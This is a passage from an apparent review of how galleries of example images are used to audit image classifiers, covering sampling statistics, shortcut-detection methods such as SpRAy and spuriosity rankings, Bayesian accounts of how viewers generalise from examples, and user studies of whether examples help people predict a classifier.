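For a pattern in 10% of the class and a gallery of nine, this is 0.9⁹, or 39%. It takes 29 images to bring the chance below 5%. Rarer patterns need far more:

| Share of the class with the pattern | Chance that nine random images all lack it | Images needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 5 |
| 25% | 7.5% | 11 |
| 10% | 39% | 29 |
| 5% | 63% | 59 |
| 1% | 91% | 299 |

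If a pattern doesn't appear in n random images from a class, we can be 95% confident that its share of the class is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the pattern's share is p, the chance that all n images miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this chance is 5% when pn is about 3.

After 60 random robins without a watermark, for instance, up to 5% of the class could still have one. The rule slightly overestimates the limit for small samples, giving 33% for nine images when the exact figure is 28%. Even so, if a gallery of nine robins shows no snow, more than a quarter of the class could still be robins in snow.

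These figures are for seeing a pattern at least once, but a single watermark among 29 images may look like an accident. If a pattern appears in 10% of images, the viewer needs 46 images to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least twice.

The basketball audit raises a slightly different problem, because both groups of people were common and the question was whether their shares had shifted. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how many images were inspected, but Stock and Cisse say only that they inspected a "reduced subset" of the prototypes and criticisms. The reported shares of 78% and 44% would fit 39 and 22 images out of 50, but also seven and four out of only nine. If the true share of prototypes with a Black person were 53%, seven or more out of nine would have one by chance 12% of the time, and eight or more out of ten about 8% of the time. For 39 or more out of 50, the chance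 would be less than 0.1%.

The criticisms strengthen the case. If there were ten prototypes and ten criticisms, with Black people in eight of the prototypes and two of the criticisms, chance would produce a split at least that strong in that direction only about 1% of the time. So the two groups probably did differ, even if they were small. The comparison with 53% is less reliable, because that figure describes the training images, while the paper's printed prototypes and criticisms are test images. A random sample from the same pool would have been a better baseline.

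This arithmetic fails if the gallery contains only typical images. The formula (1 − p)ⁿ assumes every image is equally likely to be chosen, but a rule that favours typical images makes the chance depend on an image's content. Suppose 10% of the robin images have a watermark that moves their embeddings away from the class average. A rule that picks the images closest to the average could then leave out every watermarked image, whether it picks nine images or 299, so we could conclude almost nothing about the class from their absence.

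The opposite can also happen if the watermark makes the classifier more confident. A gallery of its most confident predictions might then consist entirely of watermarked robins, even though 90% of the class has no watermark. This would be a valuable clue only to someone who had also looked at a random sample and knew that watermarks were uncommon.

### Sorting the images first

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare patterns. Several methods speed up the search by using a network to sort the images so that those with the same shortcut end up side by side.

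Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe a method called SpRAy in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals. SpRAy makes a heatmap for every image in a class and groups images with similar heatmaps. A person then looks at the images in each group, which amounts to a gallery for each way the classifier recognises the class.

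The method was tested on the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, with an older kind of classifier that used hand-designed features. It found four clusters. In one, the heatmaps marked the horse and rider, and in another they marked hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, they marked a source tag in the corner of the picture. One of these two clusters contained upright pictures and the other contained wide ones.

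About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, so a random sample of nine would include at least one tagged picture 87% of the time. Yet researchers had been using the collection without noticing the problem, because they had no reason to pay attention to the tags.

When the researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a Ferrari, the output changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely affected a deep network trained on the same photographs. Horse galleries could have looked much the same for both classifiers, so the researchers needed the editing test to show that only one of them depended on the tag.

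SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the deep network. The researchers had padded the photographs to make them square, and the network had learned to use the padding, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye, but the clusters suggested it, and changing the padding strongly affected the output.

Clustering also reduces the number of images needed. If 5% of a class forms its own cluster, a few pictures from that cluster are enough to show the pattern, whereas a random sample would need 59. But this works only if the clusters form. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried SpRAy on small data sets with very strong shortcuts, where as few as eight training images of a kind went against the shortcut. One of their classifiers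 judged whether people were smiling and relied on how bold a watermark was. It was right on 94% of the validation images, where the watermark usually matched the smile, but on only 51.3% of test images in which every combination of watermark and smile was equally common.

They found that SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or the exceptions rare. For some data sets, they got usable clusters only after a lot of tuning, and they doubted that someone who didn't already know about the shortcut could have found the same clusters. This is a serious weakness because SpRAy is meant to find unknown shortcuts.

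Another approach is to split the classifier's score for a class into parts and look at the images that score highest on each. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They took the weighted features that add up to the class score and found the main directions in which these varied across the training images of the class. The score then becomes

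score(x) = constant + Σ α_l(x)

where α_l(x) is the contribution of direction l to the score of image x. For each of ten directions, a person saw the five training images with the largest contributions, their heatmaps, and an image generated to increase the contribution. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person had checked the results, they had 322 suspect features in 233 classes.

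For "hummingbird", one row of images showed bird feeders. A feeder is clearly visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images, so a random gallery of nine would include no feeders 23% of the time. A viewer might reasonably ignore a single feeder in a random gallery, but five in a row are much harder to ignore.

Neuhaus and colleagues then searched for photographs of feeders without hummingbirds. Four classifiers labelled the ones they selected "hummingbird", including some that showed bees, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. They then collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features, showing the feature without the object. On average, the network they had used for the search scored genuine members of a class higher than these photographs only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Other networks did better, and some trained on larger collections reached about 92%.

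These real photographs are convincing evidence that the mistakes happen. They don't show how often a feeder causes them, because the researchers kept a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers made the mistake on it.

*Spuriosity Rankings* sorts all the images in a class by how strongly a shortcut appears in them. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, had people examine the five network features that contributed most to each ImageNet class, using the five images that activated each feature most. They marked 630 features in 357 classes as having nothing essential to do with the class. The ranking score for an image x is then

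(1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} (r_i(x) − μ_i)/σ_i

where S is the set of marked features for the class, r_i(x) is the activation of feature i, and μ_i and σ_i are its mean and standard deviation within the class. For "otter", the images at the top of the ranking show otters in water and those at the bottom show otters on land. The bottom of the ranking therefore supplies the equivalent of a cow on a beach without anyone having to go and photograph one.

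Wang and colleagues compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images of each class. All 89 models they tested were less accurate on the lowest-ranked images, by 10% to 30%. Part of the gap may have another cause, since an otter on land might also be further away or in an unusual pose. In 15.7% of the classes, accuracy was instead lower on the highest-ranked images. For "car wheel", the shortcut was the body of the car, and accuracy was 54.2% lower on the images where this shortcut was strongest, presumably because the models output a type of car instead.

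The method also unexpectedly found a pattern involving race in a collection of celebrity portraits that researchers use to study shortcuts involving gender. The top images for some hair-colour features showed people of the same race. Wang and colleagues infer that a classifier might associate brown skin with brown hair and fail on brown-skinned people with blond hair. As with the basketball prototypes, the images are a reason to test for this bias, but only a test can confirm it.

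People can miss a shortcut if they look at only five features and those features are too similar. Neuhaus and colleagues looked at the top five features for "hummingbird" and found similar kinds of image for each, with no sign of the feeder that the classifier used as a shortcut.

### Tracing a mistake back to the training images

Sometimes an image that a classifier gets wrong contains no evidence of the shortcut behind the error. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, put a red square in the corner of the sheep pictures in a training set of sheep and cows. The classifier then often labelled sheep without the square as cows. On one such image, a Grad-CAM heatmap mostly highlighted the sheep, and it couldn't have highlighted the square because the image didn't contain one.

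Their method looks at the training images instead. It scores each training image z by comparing the direction of its gradient with that of the test image's gradient, a measure that did well in Hanawa and colleagues' tests:

S(z, z_test) = cos(∇L(z), ∇L(z_test))

The method then calculates how much each pixel of the training image affects S and overlays the result on the image as a heatmap. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the heatmap on the one shown in the paper highlighted the square.

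In another experiment, Bacha and George added a coloured patch to some of the dog pictures in a training set, varying the share from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the classifier more often labelled ships with the patch "dog", and more of the most important training pixels fell inside the patch. That is a good sign, but Bacha and George knew what they were looking for, and a coloured patch is much easier to highlight than the compression in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment. They also didn't test whether people could find the shortcut this way.

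### Do people notice a shortcut that nobody mentioned?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested people. They built pairs of classifiers, one normal and one with a known shortcut. The shortcut was a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a classifier relied on the shortcut, they added it to images from other classes and counted how often the output changed to the class associated with it. They required this to happen more than 85% of the time for the classifiers with the shortcut and less than 10% for the normal ones.

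They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told only some of the participants about possible shortcuts. Participants saw no explanation or one of three kinds: heatmaps, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or scores from TCAV. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept, such as stripes, that someone has specified with example images. The median ratings were:

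| | Normal, not told | Defective, not told | Normal, told | Defective, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The median rating amounted to rejecting a defective classifier only when people had been warned and were using TCAV, which had tested the shortcut by name. With influential training images, the median was the same for good and defective classifiers, whether or not people had been warned. Medians on a five-point scale could hide some differences, but the ratings would surely have changed if the images had made the shortcut obvious.

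Adebayo and colleagues suggest why the images didn't help. If the test image contains the shortcut, more of its influential training images will too, but someone has to choose such a test image and then notice what the images have in common. They also found that the influential images for defective classifiers were more likely to belong to the correct class. Someone checking whether the examples looked sensible could therefore have trusted the defective classifier more.

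The participants saw influential images rather than class galleries, so a large random gallery might have worked better. In contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts, but it evaluates the explanation methods themselves rather than people's use of them. Both results could be right if the explanations contain traces of a shortcut that people tend to overlook.

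### An audit procedure

A reasonable audit has four steps: sample, form a hypothesis, count and intervene. Suppose someone wants to audit the class "hummingbird".

An auditor should begin with about 60 random images that the classifier labels "hummingbird", none of them from the training set. If a pattern appears in 5% of all such images, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one example. The auditor should also look at hummingbirds that the classifier missed, since a classifier that relies on feeders may fail when there isn't one. Prototypes, criticisms and clusters can suggest other patterns to look for, but the auditor should keep them separate from the random sample because they don't show how common a pattern is in the class.

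The next task is to list whatever recurs in the pictures but isn't part of a hummingbird, such as feeders, red flowers or a watermark. Several people should do this separately, ideally including someone who knows how the photographs were collected. An image generator can suggest more. In one method Delzer and Bender tested, the generator makes counterfactual images, which change the classifier's prediction, and an expert judges whether each one really shows the new class. If the prediction changed from "not smiling" to "smiling" but only the watermark changed in the image, the watermark is a likely shortcut. In their experiments, another network acted as the expert. Each suspicion should then become a definite claim, such as "the classifier recognises hummingbirds more often when a feeder is visible".

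The auditor should test the claim on new images, because the ones that suggested it will tend to support it. Someone who can't see the classifier's predictions should mark which hummingbird pictures contain a feeder, and the auditor can then compare the classifier's accuracy on pictures with and without one. With 100 pictures in each group, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points.

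An auditor who checks many features will also get false alarms. If 32 features have no effect and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81%, assuming the tests are independent. *SpurLens* (2025), a method for finding shortcuts in language models that accept images, has GPT-4 propose 32 possible features for each class and picks the one with the largest gap in performance. To account for chance, it compares that gap with the largest gap from 16 random rankings of the images, averaged over 16 repetitions.

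Finally, the auditor should change the feature and see whether the output changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the source tag from horse pictures and added it to a picture of a car. For hummingbirds, the auditor could edit feeders out of some pictures and into others, then repeat the edits with a different object of the same size, in case the editing itself affects the classifier.

Some features, such as a person's race, are hard to edit without changing other things. Matched photographs are a sensible alternative in those cases, provided that whoever matches them hasn't seen the predictions. Suppose the basketball audit had used 50 such pairs, and the classifier had treated both photographs alike in 38 of them. Suppose also that, of the other 12 pairs, it had output "basketball" only for the Black player in ten and only for the white player in two. Chance alone would produce a split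 at least that uneven in that direction about 2% of the time.

The rule of three also applies to these tests. If none of 30 edits changes the predicted class, editing the feature could still change it in up to about 10% of similar images.

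## What rule do people infer from a few images?

Most people who see a gallery will look at a few pictures, form an idea of what the classifier does and act on it, without running an audit like the one for hummingbirds. Psychologists have long studied this kind of inference, often by testing how people learn a word's meaning from a few examples. Their results probably apply to galleries too, because a gallery also attaches a label to a few examples and leaves the viewer to infer what else the label covers.

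Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, describe a child who hears an adult call a Dalmatian named Max a "dog". From this example, the word could mean Dalmatians, dogs, mammals, animals, spotted things or running things. Yet children of two or three usually get such words about right from a few examples, even if nobody shows them what isn't a dog. They can't do this just by ruling out meanings that don't fit the examples, because too many would remain. Xu and Tenenbaum propose that learners instead judge how probable each meaning is, given the examples.

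### Three golden retrievers

Suppose a gallery for an unnamed class shows three golden retrievers, and the viewer is considering two rules, "golden retriever" and "dog". The collection behind the gallery contains 100 photographs of golden retrievers and 1,000 photographs of dogs in total. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a rule h after seeing the images X is

p(h | X) ∝ p(X | h) p(h)

where p(h) is how plausible the rule seemed beforehand and p(X | h) is the chance of getting these images if the rule is right. If someone drew n images at random from everything the rule covers, that chance is

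p(X | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ

where |h| is the number of images the rule covers. For three images, this is one in a million for "golden retriever" and one in a billion for "dog", so the gallery favours "golden retriever" by 1,000 to 1. Psychologists call this the size principle. When several rules fit the examples, the smaller ones gain, and their advantage multiplies with every further example. Put less formally, it would be a strange coincidence to draw three golden retrievers if the label covered every dog.

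Now suppose the images come from someone who owns golden retrievers, photographed three of them and ran the classifier, which gave all three the same label. Both rules predict that label for a golden retriever with certainty, so the ratio is 1 to 1, and the same three photographs provide no evidence about which rule is right.

The viewer's conclusion also depends on p(h). "Dog" is a more ordinary category than "golden retriever", so suppose the viewer starts out thinking it 20 times as likely. To judge whether a poodle would get the label, the viewer adds up the probabilities of all the rules that include poodles, which here means only "dog":

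| Golden retrievers seen | Chance that a poodle gets the label, if the viewer assumes a random draw | The same chance, if the viewer assumes the images were picked for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 95% |
| 2 | 17% | 95% |
| 3 | 2% | 95% |

A viewer who assumes a random draw becomes less willing to include poodles with each new picture, even though every picture shows a dog.

The factor of ten depends on the collection, not on how many dogs there are in the world. If the collection held 500 golden retrievers and 50 other dogs, it would contain 1.1 times as many dogs as golden retrievers, and the three images would favour "golden retriever" over "dog" by only 1.3 to 1. Viewers rarely know what the collection contained, so even someone who applies the size principle perfectly may badly misjudge the strength of the evidence.

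The same reasoning applies to features that vary by degree. Suppose the bird fills between 20% and 40% of the frame in every picture in a gallery. A rule that accepts anything from 10% to 50% covers twice the range of one that accepts only 20% to 40%, so three pictures count against the wider rule by a factor of 8 and nine pictures by a factor of 512. If the birds had filled between 20% and 80% of the frame, nine pictures would count against a rule that accepts 10% to 90% by a factor of only 13. Viewers should therefore extend the label more freely along features that vary widely in the gallery than along features that stay nearly the same.

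### Do people reason this way?

People follow the theory to some extent. In three experiments with adults and children, Xu and Tenenbaum found that it fitted the answers better than rival accounts did. In this line of work, participants who saw three Dalmatians with the made-up name "fep" applied the name only to other Dalmatians. Spencer, Perone and colleagues later found that this happened only when people saw the examples all at once. When the examples came one after another, people didn't generalise narrowly, even from six examples instead of three. The theory's 1/|h|ⁿ calculation gives the same result in either case, so Spencer and colleagues put the effect down to attention, memory and visual comparison. A gallery shows its images all at once, so people should generalise narrowly from it whichever explanation is right.

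For galleries, it matters more whether people consider how someone chose the examples. In a second study, Xu and Tenenbaum found that learners restricted a new word to the most similar objects when a knowledgeable teacher had picked the examples, but not when the learners had picked them. Lewis and Frank tried to replicate this in five experiments, four online and one in person. Together, the experiments showed the same effect, but smaller. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed the size principle more often when the task made clear that the examples were random draws from the category, though they didn't follow it consistently.

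When a gallery is presented as an explanation, viewers probably assume the images were chosen to teach them, which would encourage them to infer a narrow rule. A caption saying how the images were chosen should change that inference somewhat, but the effects in these experiments are too weak to rely on a caption alone.

The other term, p(h), is how likely a viewer thinks a rule is before seeing any images, and it causes a different problem. Xu and Tenenbaum describe earlier evidence that children expect a noun to name a kind of whole object, and that two-year-olds extend a new name to things of the same shape rather than the same texture, size or colour. These expectations help with learning words because adults mostly use nouns that way. But a classifier may well respond to texture, or to something close to "spotted things". If a viewer's p(h) for that rule is zero, no number of images can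 make the rule seem more likely, because multiplying zero by the evidence still gives zero.

### Typical images and the viewer who assumes a random draw

Suppose 30% of the images that a classifier labels "dog" show golden retrievers, and that these lie closest to the average embedding of the class. A gallery of the nine images closest to the average will then show nine golden retrievers. A random draw of nine images from the class would do this only about once in 50,000 galleries, so a viewer who thinks the images were drawn at random will naturally conclude that the class consists almost entirely of golden retrievers.

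But, as with the watermarked robins, the selection rule decided which images would appear, so the gallery isn't evidence about the rest of the class. A larger gallery makes the misunderstanding worse, because a viewer who saw 20 golden retrievers would put the odds of a coincidence at about one in 29 billion.

Selection rules that aim to cover the class make rare images look common. For example, the redstart took up half of the k-medoids gallery.

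Labeling the gallery "the nine most typical of 960 images", for example, would help. Adding a row of randomly drawn images would probably help more, because the viewer could see the variety without having to allow for how the images were chosen.

### Too broad and too narrow

A viewer's rule is too broad if it includes images that the classifier puts in another class. For example, someone who sees nine robins on grass might conclude that the classifier recognises robins anywhere, which is wrong if it misses robins in snow. A rule is too narrow if it leaves out images that the classifier puts in the class, such as redstarts that it labels "robin".

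Viewers can also bring their own idea of a robin and assume that the classifier shares it. In this example, the viewer's rule would be too broad because it includes robins in snow, and too narrow because it excludes redstarts. The viewer would have made the same predictions without seeing the gallery, so choosing better images may not change them.

In the slides for a talk on MMD-critic, Kim and colleagues argue that people reason from examples but tend to over-generalise, and they present adding criticisms to prototypes as a way to minimise this. They want the examples to show minorities as well as majorities, so by over-generalising they apparently mean assuming that what is true of the typical members is true of all of them. That belief is too broad, but it makes too narrow a rule for deciding what belongs to the class, because it leaves out the unusual members.

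A criticism can correct a rule that is too narrow by showing a class member that the prototypes would not have suggested. Like any other image from the class, it can't correct a rule that is too broad. It might even make a viewer's rule too broad. Someone who sees one redstart among the robins and assumes it is an ordinary sample from the class may decide that the label covers most small birds.

Kim and colleagues did not test whether criticisms reduce over-generalisation. Their slides report a pilot study in which three people answered 21 questions each, assigning a new image to one of two groups after seeing all the images in the groups, the prototypes, the prototypes with criticisms, or a small random selection. The study measured their accuracy and speed. Accuracy alone can't show whether someone's idea of a group was too broad or too narrow, and three people are too few to show much.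 A proper test would include separate questions about unusual members of a class and similar-looking images outside it. It would also show everyone the same number of images, since adding criticisms to a set of prototypes otherwise also increases the number of images people see.

### Belief projection

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) studied belief projection, in which people assume that a classifier will answer as they would. They tried to counter it by choosing examples with Bayesian Teaching, a method that simulates the viewer and looks for the examples most likely to lead that simulated viewer to the right conclusion about the classifier.

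One of their images shows a barn that the classifier labelled "flagpole". The explanation consists of two training images of flagpoles and two of barns. For each candidate set of four, the method calculates the probability that the simulated viewer will expect "flagpole":

f(d | flagpole pair) / (f(d | flagpole pair) + f(d | barn pair))

Here d is the image to be explained, and f measures how well d fits with a pair of examples in the classifier's embedding. If d fits the flagpole pair four times as well as the barn pair, the score is 0.8. Yang and colleagues combined 1,000 random pairs from each class, which gives a million possible sets, and counted a set as helpful if it scored above 0.8.

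For comparison, Yang and colleagues also used sets of examples that they called random. They chose these sets so that the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, rather than drawing images at random from the two classes. About half of the sets therefore pointed the simulated viewer to the wrong answer, which makes them easier to beat than an ordinary random gallery.

The researchers recruited 656 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and excluded 25 who had answered too quickly. Participants learned that a robot had been trained to classify images and sometimes made mistakes. For each of 150 images, they chose which of two classes the robot would pick, and they were not told afterwards whether they were right. The classifier was right on 50 of the images and wrong on 100. For the images it got wrong, the two options were the true class and the classifier's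 answer. Depending on the group, participants saw the four examples, heatmaps, both or neither. For some groups that saw examples, "Category A" and "Category B" replaced the class names.

Among people who saw the class names, the shares of correct predictions were:

| | No explanation | Helpful examples and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
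| All images | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Someone who knew every true class and always expected the classifier to agree would score 100% on the first row, where the classifier was right, 0% on the second, where it was wrong, and 33% overall. The people without an explanation were much closer to this than to perfect prediction. Familiarity with the classes made them better at predicting the classifier when it was right and worse when it was wrong. This is strong evidence that they projected their own judgment onto the classifier, because knowing more about barns would not otherwise make someone worse at predicting mistakes about barns.

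The full explanation helped people predict the classifier's mistakes, but they still did worse than chance. The examples seem to have contributed little to the improvement. Across all the groups, showing examples made no significant difference, whether the classifier was right or wrong. Helpful examples led to better predictions than the comparison sets when the classifier was right, but not significantly better when it was wrong. The heatmaps, by contrast, improved predictions of the classifier's mistakes and worsened predictions of its correct answers. So helpful examples mostly confirmed what people already expected, and were most useful when the classes were unfamiliar.

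The formula suggests why, since it compares the image with the four examples and has no term for what a person already believes about barns. The simulated viewer can't project its beliefs, so the method has no way to find the examples that would best stop a real person from doing so. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a companion paper by three of the same researchers (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2021), argues that every explanation method contains some model of the viewer, even if no one has written it down, and that a wrong model leads to confusing explanations. In MMD-critic, the implied viewer assumes that the images shown fairly represent the whole class.

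Projection is also more reasonable than the experiment suggests, because most classifiers in use are right far more than a third of the time. If people kept the same success rates on right and wrong answers with a classifier that was right on 90% of such images, they would predict 80% of its answers without an explanation and 75% with one. At those rates, the explanation would improve predictions overall only if the classifier was right less than about 64% of the time. It could still help someone whose job is to catch the classifier's mistakes.

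### When every image has the same background

A viewer can also see good evidence of a shortcut and not judge the classifier worse for it. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous". After saying whether the verdict was right, participants saw five other images that supposedly activated the AI similarly. They then rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. Each person did this 128 times, once with each verdict for each of 64 sets of images.

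The images differed in how far the person was from the tracks, which way they were facing, what they were doing, and the background. For each feature, either all five images matched the classified photograph or only two or three did. Images that activate the AI similarly should share the features it relies on and vary in the others. A good AI would therefore produce five images in which the person is equally close to the tracks but the scene changes. The backgrounds had no bearing on danger because they all came from one railway testing facility and differed only superficially.

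| Feature | Average rating when all five images matched | Average rating when the feature varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants gave clearly higher ratings when the three relevant features matched. For the background, the difference was not significant (p = 0.10), and ratings were higher when it matched, although they should have been higher when it varied. The paper's title refers to this case, in which an AI that takes account of the background represents the scene more precisely but does its job worse, because it may fail when the scene changes. For 40 of the 59 people, the background changed the average rating by less than five points. Another 14 preferred the same background, and five preferred variety.

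People preferred a constant background mainly when the distance varied. An AI that ignores how close someone is to the tracks but always responds to the same background has probably learned a shortcut, and people rated it higher than one that ignored both.

An instruction video had also warned participants that overly similar images raise doubts about whether the AI will work well on new ones. The evidence in front of them was strong too. If a fifth of the photographs in a collection had a certain background, the chance that five images picked without regard to background would all have it is 1 in 3,125.

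The ratings can't show whether people failed to draw this conclusion or drew it and didn't mind, because Müller and Klausing asked how well the AI had done, not which features it used. They suggest that people may have answered the easier question of which features matter for danger, and ignored the background because it doesn't matter. If so, the participants were again using their own rule in place of the AI's.

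An earlier study by Müller (2025) suggests that people may also penalise an AI for generalising sensibly. When the photograph showed someone walking on the tracks, participants gave lower ratings if the other images showed people doing various things on the tracks than if they all showed walking. They gave equally low ratings when every image showed the same wrong action. However, what someone is doing can affect how much danger they are in, so this preference is easier to defend than indifference to the background.

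The participants in the 2026 study were not railway experts, and they saw images chosen to explain one photograph at a time, not a gallery for a whole class. Still, the result is worrying for a gallery of twelve cows on grass, because a viewer might take its uniformity as a mark of quality. The repetition in real galleries would also be harder to spot than an identical scene, as in Müller and Klausing's example of images all taken in sunny weather.

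### Asking a language model to describe the gallery

Someone with a thousand classes to check may give the galleries to a language model that accepts images and ask it for the rule, much as DEXTER does with generated pictures. A language model may generalise from examples differently from a person. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 50 language models with people's on 258 published psychology experiments.

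In one of these experiments, the number game, participants see a few numbers from an unknown program and judge whether it is likely to produce another. When shown 15, 39 and 35, only 18% of people thought 41 was likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered ten times and accepted 41 every time, citing the fact that all the numbers were odd. Wu and colleagues think people weighed both a rule, "odd numbers", and similarity to numbers in the teens and thirties, while the models settled on the first compact rule that fitted.

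The size principle supports the people's caution. If the numbers run from 1 to 100, there are 50 odd numbers but only 25 numbers from 15 to 39, so three random draws that fit both rules favour "between 15 and 39" over "odd" by 8 to 1. But "odd" may still seem a more natural rule for a computer program, which is a good reason to keep both possibilities open.

*Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, an earlier study of the number game, found that several examples could lead people to apply the most specific simple rule that fitted them in an all-or-nothing way. When no simple rule fitted, as with 16, 23, 19 and 20, people judged other numbers by how close they were to the examples, and doubted those more than two or three below 16 or above 23.

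The case of 41 is also a single item with answers from only 11 people, and Wu and colleagues picked it because the models and people disagreed so strongly. They have broader evidence that a model's repeated answers vary less than the answers of different people. The variation was 72% of the human level for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus. Ten matching descriptions of a gallery from one model are therefore much weaker evidence than the same description from ten people working separately.

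The wording of a request can affect how well a model predicts the rules people infer. In the image experiments, Wu and colleagues compared ten separate answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro with its estimate of how a group of people would answer. The estimate was much closer to the real spread of human answers, with a median mismatch of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the separate answers, where 0 is a perfect match. The experiments tested predictions about people, not classifiers, but they suggest asking a model for several possible rules, with a probability for each, instead of one description. For the twelve cows on grass, a useful answer would include "cow", "grass" and "cow on grass", and would suggest testing the classifier on a cow on a beach.

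## Do example images help people predict the classifier?

A gallery of example images might help people sort new images into the right classes, predict the classifier's output, or feel that they understand the classifier. Researchers studying example images often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another. Suppose someone studies a gallery for "robin" and then sees a new photograph of a redstart, which the classifier labels "robin". The right answer is "redstart" in a sorting test, but "robin" in a test of forward prediction, where people say what the model will output on a new image. A test of felt understanding has no right answer, because people only report how well they think they understand the classifier.

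An experienced birdwatcher could pass the sorting test without seeing the example images, so only forward prediction, in which people predict the classifier's output, directly tests knowledge of the classifier. If the classifier is usually right, people can still score well on forward prediction by assuming it always is. A convincing study therefore needs a group that sees no examples, and it should report separately how well people predict the classifier's mistakes.

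### Sorting new images

Kim and colleagues defined a method as interpretable if people can predict its results correctly and efficiently, which sounds like forward prediction. But their pilot study of MMD-critic was a sorting test. The published paper, from 2016, describes four participants, one more than the slides, and six groups per question instead of two. The groups were similar animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes. Three of each person's 21 questions were for practice, and the results for the other 18 were:

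| Display | Correct | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random images | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

Guessing would give 17%. The first three displays had the same number of images, so the criticisms didn't help just by adding more images. But if the questions were split evenly among the displays, each percentage comes from only about 18 answers, and the gap between the top two rows is about two answers. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that Kim and colleagues hadn't tried randomly chosen criticisms, which might have worked just as well.

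The pilot scored every answer against the animal's true group and used no classifier's output, so it tested what people had learned about foxes.

Stock and Cisse ran a much larger sorting test, which they report in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*. Each question showed six ImageNet classes, with six images for each, and a new image from one of the classes. The researchers kept 1,600 answers, after discarding any that took less than 20 seconds or more than three minutes. They compared three ways of choosing the images:

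| Method | Six prototypes | Three prototypes and three criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial steps | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| MMD-critic | 53.2% | 50.6% |
| Classifier's confidence | 52.4% | 49.4% |

With six random images, people were right 49.8% of the time. Stock and Cisse write that adding criticisms always helps, but in their own results, accuracy with criticisms was 2 points higher for the adversarial method and about 2.5 and 3 points lower for the other two.

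These differences are too small to show that any method beats another, or that any of them beats random images. The paper gives a spread of about 3.2 points for each result, which matches the standard error expected from about 230 answers. The standard error of the difference between two results is 3.2 × √2, or about 4.5 points. A difference must be roughly twice that, about 9 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the largest gap between any two results is 7.7 points. All seven results are far above the 17% expected from guessing, so the images did help people sort. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point advantage would have required about 1,600 answers for each method.

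The larger test casts doubt on the pilot. MMD-critic's prototypes and criticisms beat random images by 32.5 points in the pilot but by only 0.8 points in the larger test, where the true advantage could be about 10 points at most after allowing for sampling error. Careful selection may matter more for telling red foxes from kit foxes than for telling apart less similar classes, but the pilot is too small to show this.

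### Predicting the output

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, tested forward prediction with a classifier that labelled photographs as related to baseball or not. They asked 149 people to say whether each of 60 photographs was about baseball and to predict the classifier's answer. Participants then learned the classifier's actual answer. For the last 40 photographs, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours.

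| Average correct predictions out of 20 | No neighbours | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| First block (neither group saw neighbours) | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Second block | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Third block | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The differences in the second and third blocks are statistically significant. However, the classifier was right on 14 photographs in every block, so someone who recognised baseball and always expected the classifier to agree would have scored 14. People without neighbours scored lower, presumably because they expected mistakes on photographs the classifier got right. People with neighbours ended up only 0.3 above 14. They may have learned to spot a few real mistakes, or just come to expect fewer mistakes.

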